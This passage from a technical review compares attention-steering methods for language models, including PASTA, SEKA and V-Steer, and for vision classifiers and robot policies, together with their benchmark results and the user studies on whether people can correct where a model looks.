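| PASTA | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.560 |
| SpotLight | 0.790 | 0.927 | 0.580 |
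| InstABoost | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0.625 |

All three methods helped with emotions, but none improved the answers to questions. The scores for questions have a margin of error of 0.07, so the apparent losses with PASTA and SpotLight may be due to chance. The paper stresses that InstABoost never did worse than the plain instruction, but the tuning made this likely. For each task, the researchers picked the factor between 1 and 20 that worked best on validation data, and a factor of 1 means no steering. SpotLight's lowest permitted target was 0.10, so tuning could not turn its steering off, and PASTA ran with fixed settings.

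Too much steering makes a model neglect the question. In one example, a model was told to sound sad and asked "How do you define art?" With SpotLight's target at 0.2, it gave a sad definition of art, but at 0.4 it only described its own sadness. With InstABoost at a factor of 19, it still answered the question. Venkateswaran and Contractor show a worse case, in which an extreme target made Qwen2.5-7B's output incoherent.

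The InstABoost paper explains the neglect with a simplified model in which the instruction and the rest of the prompt supply competing rules. If *a* instruction rules and *c* context rules apply, each context rule has a weight of 1 / (*ma* + *c*). With one instruction rule and four context rules, this weight is 0.20 without steering and 0.04 at *m* = 19. Steering weakens context that contradicts the instruction, as intended, but it weakens facts that the answer needs just as much, and at some point they no longer affect the output. The method does not distinguish useful context from the rest, so only the choice of *m* can limit the damage.

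### Amplifying a span through the output scores

A span's influence can also be raised without touching the attention weights. In Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, the model runs twice for each new token, once with the full prompt and once with the highlighted words replaced by a meaningless placeholder. The difference between the two sets of output scores approximates the influence of those words, and the method enlarges it:

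new scores = ω × (scores with the full prompt) + (1 − ω) × (scores with the words masked)

At ω = 1, the scores stay the same. Suppose the task is to count uppercase vowels, and the model is choosing between "AEIOU" and "aeiou". With the full prompt, the scores are 2.0 and 2.2, so the model would write "aeiou". With "uppercase" masked, they are 1.0 and 2.3. At ω = 1.5, the new scores are 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.50 and 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 2.3 = 2.15, so the model would write "AEIOU" instead. The formula assumes that the scores change linearly as the words' influence grows, which is only roughly true.

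Tian and Zhang developed the method because code models attend less to the request as the program they are writing gets longer. They found that failed programs were longer than successful ones even among tasks of the same difficulty. On hard tasks, failed programs averaged 784 tokens and successful ones 400. The length may not cause the failures, because a model that has misunderstood a task may also write more.

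The method reportedly raised the share of HumanEval tasks solved from 75.6% to 88.5% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and from 33.6% to 44.0% for CodeLlama-7B. On two harder benchmarks, the reported gains averaged 1.6 and 1.9 points across all models.

However, the method was applied only after the model's first program failed a test case. The baseline had one attempt per task, while the method effectively gave the model a second attempt at the tasks it had failed, so almost any change to the output could only help. Tian and Zhang do report better results than for Self-Debugging and Self-Edit, which also use failed tests to revise a program. Amplifying random words of the prompt on the same failed tasks would test more directly whether the choice of highlighted words matters.

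### Editing keys before the weights exist

PASTA needs the full table of attention weights, which fast attention kernels never store. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing the keys of the highlighted tokens before the kernel computes attention as usual.

Their method, SEKA, first learns what relevance looks like in each head. They pair a passage with a question it answers and with one it doesn't, and compare the keys of the same words in the two cases. In some heads, mostly in the middle and late layers, the keys shift in a consistent direction when the words become relevant. From such data they compute a matrix P that keeps only the part of a key lying along the relevant directions. Leaving out a second matrix that works the same way, the edit is:

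new key = k + g × Pk

The number g sets the strength of the boost. In the four-token example from the beginning, the query at "b" is (2, 0, 1, 1) and the key of "more" is (1, 0, 0, 0), which gives a scaled score of 1 and a weight of 0.197. If P keeps only the first entry and g is 0.5, the key becomes (1.5, 0, 0, 0), which raises the score to 1.5 and the weight to 0.287. If the query's first entry were 0, the score would not change. SEKA's boost depends on the query, whereas adding ln m raises a token's score equally for every query.

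A variant, AdaSEKA, learns several matrices from different kinds of task and mixes them according to the last token of the prompt. Li and colleagues tested both on three of PASTA's tasks, with a revised score for pronouns. The table shows results in percent for the largest model of each family. "Amplified output scores" is Tian and Zhang's method.

| Method | Qwen3-14B, new fact | Qwen3-14B, occupation | Qwen3-14B, pronouns | Gemma3-12B, new fact | Gemma3-12B, occupation | Gemma3-12B, pronouns |
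|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 37.6 | 85.2 | 98.4 | 45.3 | 91.3 | 93.9 |
| Asterisks around the span | 45.5 | 90.9 | 98.9 | 48.7 | 92.9 | 95.8 |
| PASTA | 76.8 | 88.5 | 91.0 | 68.3 | 94.7 | 68.5 |
| Amplified output scores | 84.2 | 57.9 | 91.6 | 93.8 | 46.9 | 86.4 |
| SEKA | 98.9 | 90.3 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 93.0 | 97.7 |
| AdaSEKA | 99.0 | 91.2 | 99.9 | 92.5 | 91.1 | 96.9 |

SEKA's big advantage is on the new facts, where the highlight marks the answer being scored. It covers one of two competing statements, and the score counts how often the model prefers that statement. On the other two tasks, asterisks did about as well as SEKA in these models. In Gemma3-4B, however, asterisks lowered the pronoun score from 41.3% with a plain prompt to 38.9%, while SEKA raised it to 81.5%.

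Amplifying the output scores cut accuracy on occupations by 27 points in one model and 44 in the other. Reading tasks have no test cases that could limit the method to failures, so these drops fit the suspicion that using it only on failures protected its results on code.

Li and colleagues also replaced the learned directions with random ones. On new facts, Qwen3-8B still scored 96.1% with random directions, compared with 99.1% with learned directions and 39.0% without steering. Gemma3-12B reached only 63.1% with random directions, so the learned directions matter much more in some models than in others. The choice of heads also mattered. Applying random directions to all heads lowered Qwen3-4B's stricter pronoun score, which counts all forms of the pronouns, from 90.5% without steering to 37.0%.

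They measured resource use with Qwen3-8B-Base on prompts of about 4,400 tokens. For memory, they measured peak use while processing ten prompts at once, which Tian and Zhang's method cannot do.

| Method | Seconds per prompt | Peak memory in GB |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.55 | 27.6 |
| SEKA | 0.58 | 27.7 |
| AdaSEKA | 0.82 | 43.2 |
| PASTA | 1.58 | 50.8 |
| Amplified output scores | 5.87 | – |

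### Editing values instead of weights

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, argue that the weights are the wrong thing to edit. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. A prompt token contributes to a head's output through its weight multiplied by its value.
2. Its direct effect on a candidate for the next word is the weight times a number that depends on the value and the candidate. If that number is near zero, even a high weight has little direct effect.
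3. Because attention weights sum to one, raising one token's weight also reduces the contributions of all the others. Multiplying the token's value by m raises its contribution equally, before rescaling, and leaves the others alone.
4. Editing weights requires the full table at every step of the output. The values of the prompt are already in a cache that the model reuses for each new token, so one edit is enough.

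The four-token example illustrates the second and third steps. The original output at "b" is (0.73, 0.39), and "more" has the value (0, 1). Multiplying the weight of "more" by 3 and rescaling gives (0.52, 0.56), so the first entry, which comes from "zero" and "b", shrinks. Multiplying its value by 3 instead gives (0.73, 0.79), which leaves the first entry unchanged. The token "or" has the value (0, 0), so tripling its weight adds nothing and reduces the other tokens' contributions, giving (0.64, 0.34). Tripling its value has no effect.

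The argument about side effects is sound, but the method still depends on the second step. Multiplying a value by 3 makes it longer without changing its direction, so a value that contributed nothing before will still contribute nothing. Zeng and colleagues address this by choosing which heads to edit. Their method, V-Steer, runs the prompt once to calculate how much each span contributes, through each head, to the first word of the answer, then edits only the heads in which the wrong span contributes more.

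The tests of V-Steer use prompts with two conflicting instructions, for example a system message (the operator's standing instructions) that asks for English and a user message that asks for French. By default, V-Steer multiplies the values of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25. In the simplest version of the test, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in 6.8% of cases without steering and 83.5% with it. Qwen2.5-7B went from 10.1% to 74.2%. Steering the weights with similar factors also worked, but did worse than V-Steer in every setting, at 58% to 79%.

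V-Steer took 10.4 milliseconds per generated token, compared with 10.3 without steering and 24.7 for steering the weights. Steering all heads instead of the selected ones raised success by 0.4 to 1.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but outputs that got stuck in repetition became 14 times as common, though still only 0.29% of all outputs.

### Emphasis without access to the model

All these methods require a model whose internals the user can change. Customers of a closed commercial model can change only the text they give it, for example by putting asterisks around words to emphasize them. The effect of asterisks has varied from harmful in LLaMA-7B to useful in Qwen3-14B.

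Another approach is to insist in the prompt that the model follow an instruction. Zeng and colleagues added the sentence "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message. In the setting where this worked best, it raised the success rate of Llama-3.1-70B from 4.9% to 31.7%, compared with 92.0% for V-Steer. It made little difference in Qwen2.5-7B. The added sentence also hardly changed which attention heads favoured the user's instruction.

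Capital letters do shift attention. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, changed only the case of letters in benchmark questions and measured the average attention weight on the target words. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main results were:

| Target words | Other text | Change in attention | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Lowercase | +2.05 points | +1.85 points |
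| Alternating case, as in "cOrReCt" | Various | +2.44 to +2.77 points | down by as much as 2.88 points |

Alternating case drew the most attention but made the answers worse, lowering Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by up to 14 points. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that the odd spelling makes the words harder for the model to interpret. A token can thus attract more weight while its value becomes less useful, and V-Steer's argument depends on this distinction.

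Ordinary users can't get the gains from capitals, because the capitalised words were the benchmark's own correct answers, which a user asking a question wouldn't normally know. Given such a strong hint, a gain of 1.85 points is small, although some models gained up to 9. People usually use capitals to make a model follow an instruction, which the main benchmarks don't test. In two models that write out their reasoning before answering, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B, changes of case typically moved accuracy by less than half a point.

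### Who chooses the span

In none of these studies did real users highlight text for their own purposes.

| Study | Highlighted text | How the text was selected |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | An instruction, a first sentence or a new fact | One rule per benchmark |
| Venkateswaran and Contractor | Instructions or supporting facts | A language model separated the instructions, and dataset labels gave the facts |
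| *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* | An instruction before the question | The researchers put it there |
| Tian and Zhang | Parts of a coding request | The researchers decided in advance |
| Li and colleagues | Three of the PASTA spans, or a range of passages | One rule per benchmark |
| Zeng and colleagues | Two conflicting instructions | Text matching, a language model or whole messages |
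| Dillitzer and colleagues | The correct answer | Dataset labels |

This matters a great deal for facts in a long document, because a user who knows where the answer is has little reason to ask. It matters less for instructions, since users generally know which sentence contains theirs.

Highlighting the wrong span takes attention away from the evidence. Suppose the evidence receives 0.20 of the attention and the user highlights another span that receives 0.10. With m = 5, the evidence's share falls to 0.14, which may be harmless. With PASTA's factor of 100, it falls to 0.02 in the steered heads.

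Steering works whether or not the highlighted text should take priority. Zeng and colleagues also used prompts from an existing benchmark, Control Illusion, that contain two conflicting requirements, one from someone with high authority, such as a chief executive, and one from someone with low authority, such as an intern. Llama-3.1-8B followed the higher authority in 42.1% of cases. When they boosted the lower authority's requirement and weakened the other, this fell to 14.9%. They intended to correct a bias toward authority, but if a user highlighted an outdated requirement by mistake, the model would presumably follow it just as readily.

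Highlights that are too broad cause a milder version of the problem. Zeng and colleagues tried boosting the whole system message and weakening the whole user message, which saves the work of finding the exact instructions. In tests with a direct conflict, this usually worked nearly as well as precise spans. But the user message often contains the task itself, so weakening it can hurt performance. On one group of tasks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.1% without steering, 45.5% with precise spans and 15.4% with whole messages. On MMLU, a general knowledge test with nothing to correct, whole-message steering lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 66.1% to 57.6%. Weakening the user message by a quarter instead of three quarters limited the loss to 1.9 points. At that setting, the model still followed the system message in 60.6% of cases in the simplest conflict test.

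Li and colleagues tested highlighting a large part of a long input by giving models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Models usually do worst when that passage is in the middle, so they highlighted roughly passages 5 to 25. SEKA then raised accuracy for answers in the middle so much that models did best there. With a carefully chosen number of attention heads, accuracy was about even across positions, with little loss at the beginning and end. Highlighting all 30 passages removed the benefit and could slightly lower accuracy for answers in the middle. PASTA mostly made models less accurate than they were without steering, whichever passages were highlighted.

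The model can also choose which span to attend to. In AutoPASTA, a successor to PASTA, the model picks out the sentence to emphasise, and the software steers attention toward it. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes tags naming the parts of the context it needs. A mask hides the rest and can be lifted later. The method needs no training, and the paper applies it with one fixed prompt to 15 tasks and contexts of up to 244,000 tokens. It is partly meant to save computation, since the model no longer has to read the hidden parts from memory.

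Letting the model choose which passage to highlight saves the user from searching for it, but relies on the model's judgement of what matters. A model that overlooked the words "zero or more" when writing a program may also overlook them when asked which part of the request is important. For such errors, a user's highlight adds information that the model's own choice would lack.

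## Correcting where a vision model looks at inference time

To correct a vision model while it runs, a user has to notice that it is looking in the wrong place, show it where to look instead, and judge the new answer. Researchers have mostly studied these tasks separately, and the user studies give little evidence that people do them well.

### Noticing an error from an attention map

*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) tested whether attention maps help people anticipate a model's mistakes. Participants saw a photograph and a question, but not the model's answer, and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. They earned a bonus for accuracy. Some also saw a heat map of the attention weights in the model's last layer, averaged over heads.

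People without a map predicted correctly 57.18% of the time, and people with a map 56.87%. The groups gave 3,300 and 3,000 ratings, which puts the effect of the maps between about −3 and 2 percentage points. The true range is somewhat wider because five people rated each question.

The maps misled people because they looked equally sensible for right and wrong answers. Participants were more likely to expect a right answer when the map marked a relevant region. To measure relevance, Ray and colleagues correlated the model's maps with the mouse-deblurring maps of Das and colleagues. The correlation averaged 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. In one example, the model was asked what kind of truck a photograph showed. The map highlighted the truck, but the model answered "pickup" when the truck was a dump truck.

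More human-like maps did not solve this problem. Ray and colleagues trained an added module to predict where a person would look. Its maps had correlations of 0.57 when the model answered correctly and 0.54 when it answered incorrectly, so a user would see a convincing map in both cases.

They also built error maps, which highlight regions where the model is likely to go wrong. A second network learns to predict whether the model will fail, and gradients show which parts of the image contribute to that prediction. The table gives the share of participants' predictions that were correct.

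| What participants saw | All questions | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and question only | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% |
| Attention map | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% |
| Attention map from the most informative head, and error map | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% |
| Human-like map, and error map | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% |

Error maps helped people recognise failures, but overall accuracy rose by only about 3 points. The network behind the maps was about 70% accurate at predicting failure, so telling users its prediction would probably have helped them more than showing them a heat map.

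In everyday use, people also see the model's answer. Someone who reads "pickup" next to a picture of a dump truck can notice the mistake without a map. A map would be most useful when the user can't judge the answer, but that user may not know which region is relevant either.

### Showing the model a region

Once a user has found the right region, software can raise the attention weights on its patches, using the same formula as for a highlighted span of text. The user can also edit the image by drawing a box, blurring the background or cropping. Editing the image works with closed models too, and the automatic highlighting described earlier does it without a user. However, blurring and cropping can remove context. For example, a model can't determine whether a man is standing to the left of a van from a crop that shows only the man.

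Other models are trained to accept a region as an additional input. *From Structure to Synergy*, a 2026 survey, describes several such models, including Ferret, which samples image features from regions of any shape, and GPT4ROI, which places a region's features among the words of the instruction.

A model's accuracy can depend heavily on how a mark is drawn. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) compared 16 marker styles that differed in size, shape, colour and label position. Changing only the style shifted accuracy by up to 21% on the same images and questions, and often changed which model ranked higher. If an answer is still wrong after the user has drawn a box, the way the box is drawn may be the cause.

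Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Computing for Referring Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared several of these approaches. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B which of two named objects, or which of two texts, was in a marked box. Their own method is ControlMLLM++.

| Method | Objects | Text |
|---|---|---|
| No region given | 54.72% | 57.42% |
| Edited attention weights | 36.24% | 50.00% |
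| Region highlighted in colour | 55.10% | 59.04% |
| Background blurred | 73.39% | 84.62% |
| Ferret, trained to accept regions | 71.71% | 58.70% |
| ControlMLLM++ | 71.19% | 74.66% |

Without a region, the model could not identify which object the question referred to, so it scored close to chance. The test therefore measures how well each method conveys the user's intended region to the model, not how often redirecting attention corrects a wrong answer to an ordinary question.

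Editing the attention weights did worse than giving no region at all, but the edit was extreme. Wu and colleagues added 10 to the attention scores of the region, which multiplies its weights by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before rescaling. A region that had 0.1% of a head's attention would then get 96%. PASTA's factor of 100, which was already too strong for steering every head in LLaMA-7B, would give the same region 9%. The result is little evidence of how gentler steering would perform, although Wu and colleagues report that the right strength differs from image to image.

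When the user drew a box around the object, blurring the background did better than ControlMLLM++. Wu and colleagues treat blurring as an upper limit on what the model can recognise and list it for reference only. It is also the simplest option for a user who wants to know what is inside a box. When the user outlined the object exactly, ControlMLLM++ scored 73.00% and blurring scored 71.32%.

### Adjusting the image tokens during a run

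ControlMLLM++ leaves both the picture and the model's parameters unchanged. It adds a small correction to the vectors that represent the image patches, and calculates a new correction for each image and question:

1. The user marks a region with a box, an outline, a scribble or a point.
2. The model processes the image and the question up to the start of the answer. The software averages the attention from this position to the image over the middle layers, where text and image interact most.
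3. It computes the loss (1 − s)², where s is the share of this attention that falls inside the region. Scribbles and points have no area, so the software gives patches more credit the closer they are to the mark.
4. It calculates how the loss responds to each entry of the image vectors and adjusts the correction to reduce it. Three such updates are enough for objects, and one for text.
5. The model writes its answer with the corrected vectors.

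The loss is 0.64 if 20% of the attention to the image is inside the region, and 0.16 if 60% is. This resembles attention supervision, except that the training signal changes a temporary correction for one question and leaves the model unchanged.

Moving attention did not always change the answer. Wu and colleagues show a case in which the model attended to the right region but still gave the same wrong answer, which they attribute to habits learned from text. They therefore added a step that compares the output scores with and without the correction and enlarges the difference. This step uses the same formula as Tian and Zhang's method for text, with ω set to 1.7.

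An earlier version of the method reached 60.59% on objects. A better optimiser and a narrower choice of attention weights raised this to 68.02%, and comparing the output scores raised it to 71.19%. The last step added about 3 of the 16 points that the method gained over the model without a region.

The benefit was much smaller for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had already learned to accept regions. Its accuracy on objects rose from 78.81% to 79.20%, about six more correct answers out of 1,548. On text, it rose from 81.91% to 88.23%. So with a recent model, it makes sense to try the model's own way of specifying a region first.

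The method also takes much more time and memory for short answers. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a six-token answer took 2.54 seconds instead of 0.94, and memory use rose from 7.6 to 21.3 GB. The method needs access to gradients, so it doesn't work on closed models, and it handles only one region at a time.

### A classifier trained to accept rough marks

A user in a hurry may mark only part of what matters in an image. *Visual Attention Prompted Prediction and Learning* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains an image classifier to work with such incomplete marks. The user labels some areas as indispensable and others, such as a scanning artefact, as excluded. The rest count as undecided.

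The software fills in the undecided areas with a perturbation test. It creates 5,000 random masks that keep every indispensable pixel, remove every excluded one, and keep each undecided pixel with 10% probability. It then runs the classifier on the masked images and gives an undecided pixel a high value if the classifier was confident on the images that included it. Finally, the software multiplies the original image by the completed map, and the classifier makes its prediction from the result.

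The formula measures confidence in the image's labelled class, but in practical use a new image has no label, and the paper does not specify which class to use instead.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues also trained a second classifier that receives only the image. During training, a loss keeps its parameters and internal activations close to those of the first classifier, so that it can learn from the marks and still work without them.

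The table compares accuracy on four tasks. RES-G is an earlier method that learns from human maps in training but gets no marks at inference time.

| Task | Labels only | RES-G | Rough marks, not completed | Completed marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic tumours | 85.09% | 89.89% | 89.25% | 92.31% |
| Lung nodules | 66.40% | 68.56% | 67.18% | 69.45% |
| Gender of people in photographs | 68.35% | 71.33% | – | 73.36% |
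| Natural or urban scenes | 93.42% | 95.91% | – | 96.39% |

Completed marks gave the best accuracy on all four tasks, but they beat RES-G by only 0.5 to 2.4 points, and RES-G did not need a person to mark each new image. On the two medical tasks, rough marks without completion did slightly worse than RES-G.

The marks came from existing annotations, so these figures don't measure what clinicians would gain by sketching on a scan. An annotator who knows the diagnosis may also reveal part of it through the mark. The choice between the two approaches depends on whether someone will look at each image anyway. GRADIA, described earlier, instead uses people's corrections to retrain the classifier.

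### Judging a bird classifier after editing its attention

In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues let people redirect a classifier and then asked them to decide whether to trust it. The classifier, CHM-Corr, identifies bird species. It finds the 50 most similar training images as candidates, divides the new photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, and compares these with matching patches in each candidate. The most similar candidates determine the species.

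The researchers added an interface, CHM-Corr++, that lets users select the patches the classifier compares. This is more direct than raising an attention weight, because the comparison excludes any patch the user leaves out. In one example, the classifier used only patches on a bird's body and misidentified a cardinal as a summer tanager. When the user added the beak, it identified the bird correctly.

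The 18 participants were machine-learning experts, mostly master's and doctoral students. They saw a photograph, the classifier's prediction and five training images that supported it, with matching patches marked. They then accepted or rejected the original prediction. In the editable version, they could first change the patches and see the prediction and supporting images update. They changed the patches 1.93 times per decision on average.

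Nguyen and colleagues drew the photographs from a set of 600, half of which the classifier had identified correctly, so guessing would score 50%. Participants made 1,400 decisions in 70 rounds of 20.

| | Fixed explanations | Editable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 28 | 42 |
| Decisions | 560 | 840 |
| Correct decisions | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Correct when the classifier was right | 85.21% | 86.79% |
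| Correct when the classifier was wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |

Editing made almost no difference (p = 0.749). In both versions, people accepted about 40% of the wrong predictions.

### Why changing the prediction did not help people decide

A separate breakdown of the editable version shows how people responded to what the classifier did after an edit:

| Original prediction | After editing | Correct decisions |
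|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.80% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong species | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong species | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right species | 65.43% |

People evidently trusted stable predictions more, which helped when the predictions were right and hurt when they were wrong. An edit could also make a correct prediction wrong and lead people to doubt the correct answer.

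If the five rows cover all decisions, a rough estimate from the averages is that about 26% of right predictions changed after editing, compared with between 53% and 72% of wrong ones, so a change was evidence of error. But a person who rejected every prediction that changed and accepted every one that didn't would have been correct only 64% to 73% of the time. People already reached 72.68% with fixed explanations, so knowing whether a prediction changed could help only if they combined it well with what they saw in the images.

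Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The birds were mostly large and centred, so the classifier's original attention was usually good enough. Some errors also could not be corrected, because the correct species might not appear among the 50 candidates. In one case, edits led the classifier to predict four wrong sparrow species for a chipping sparrow, but never the right one.

The participants' expertise may also have affected the results. They knew about machine learning, but choosing useful patches requires knowing where two species differ, such as in the beak or the wing. The study also recorded only whether users rejected the model's original answer, so it would have missed the benefit to a user who changed that answer from "summer tanager" to "cardinal" and adopted the new one.

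The sample is too small to show that editing has no effect. The spread between rounds gives a 95% interval of about −5 to 6 points for the difference. The reported p-value is consistent with treating all 70 rounds as independent, although they came from only 18 people. Accounting for repeated rounds by the same person would probably widen the interval. The result rules out a very large benefit for similar people and photographs, but an improvement of 5 points remains possible.

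### Correcting features instead of regions

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that people could influence a model without making better decisions. The study used classifiers that first predict features people can name, such as plaques and scales in a skin image, and then base their answer on those features. Users could correct each feature with a slider and see the answer update.

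Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten skin images. Those who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. The model was right on 70% of the images. Participants who also saw a heat map for each feature were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for those who did not, but with 12 participants this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.09).

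In a second experiment, 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model that read the cards from an image. Seeing the features improved their decisions compared with seeing only the suggested move (p = 0.042). Being able to correct the features did not significantly improve decisions further. However, when people used the sliders, they agreed with the model 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% otherwise. Interaction may therefore increase trust more than accuracy.

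Only 23 of the 52 participants who had the sliders chose to use them, so users and non-users may have differed in other ways. The users' corrections usually made the features more accurate, but the model's final answers improved only in a blackjack version that Furby and colleagues had deliberately made less accurate. The researchers suggest that the models weighted the features differently from people, so a correct feature did not always lead to a correct answer.

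### A predicted gaze marker for robots

A robot has to decide where to look too often during a task for a person to correct it each time. *Gaze Prompts* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a small network to supply the marks. Operators wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled a two-armed robot through 200 demonstrations of each of six tasks while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

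The researchers drew a crosshair at the operator's gaze position on every image from the robot's head camera. They used these images to fine-tune π₀, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. They separately trained the small network to predict the gaze position from the last three images and the instruction. When the robot works alone, this network places the crosshair, so the robot doesn't need an eye tracker.

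For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained one version of π₀ without gaze and another with a gaze-based attention loss that Pani and Yang had proposed for robots. The robot trained with this loss gets no marker after training. Each figure below is the share of 50 attempts that succeeded.

| Task | No gaze | Gaze as a training loss | Gaze marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls of a named colour | 38% | 60% | 72% |
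| Stack two cubes in order | 30% | 44% | 52% |
| Clear a table | 16% | 8% | 44% |
| Fold a towel | 42% | 20% | 44% |
| Put a toilet roll on a spindle | 18% | 44% | 72% |
| Catch a rolling ball | 14% | 24% | 52% |
| Average | 26.3% | 33.3% | 56.0% |

Over all six tasks, the marker's advantage over the training loss is too large to attribute to chance. It may still partly reflect the choice of settings, because Zhou and colleagues kept the loss weight from the original method, which used artificial gaze data.

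Removing the marker from the bowl-stacking model at inference time lowered success from 72% to 58%, close to the 60% of the model trained with the loss. This suggests that the model uses the marker during the task, not only during training. But success without the marker was still 20 points above that of the model trained without gaze, so more than half of the improvement may come from training.

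Fifty attempts are too few to be sure of either conclusion. The drop from 72% to 58% is a difference of seven successes, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 32 points. Reliably detecting a true difference of 14 points would take about 180 attempts with the marker and 180 without. The model had also seen a crosshair in every training image from the head camera, so some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar image rather than the missing information.

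The ball-catching task provides a better test of the marker's content. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of marker:

| Marker | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted human gaze | 52% | 38.5–65.2% |
| Calculated future position of the ball | 38% | 25.9–51.8% |
| Current position of the ball | 12% | 5.6–23.8% |
| Random position | 10% | 4.3–21.4% |
| None | 14% | 7.0–26.2% |

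The random marker, a random-target control, shows that a crosshair alone does not help. Marking the ball's current position did not help either, although the detector placed the marker on the ball in 94.5% of checked images. The robot needed information about where the ball was going. About 0.9 seconds before moving the robot's arm, operators looked near where the ball would arrive, and the predicted gaze gives the robot some of this foresight. The intervals for gaze and the calculated future position overlap widely, so 50 attempts don't show which is better.

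The gaze predictor can also put the crosshair in the wrong place. Its average error was about 10 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide, and the system draws the crosshair even when the prediction is very uncertain. Zhou and colleagues did not examine how often the predictor was confidently wrong, or whether a person watching the robot could move a misplaced crosshair in time.
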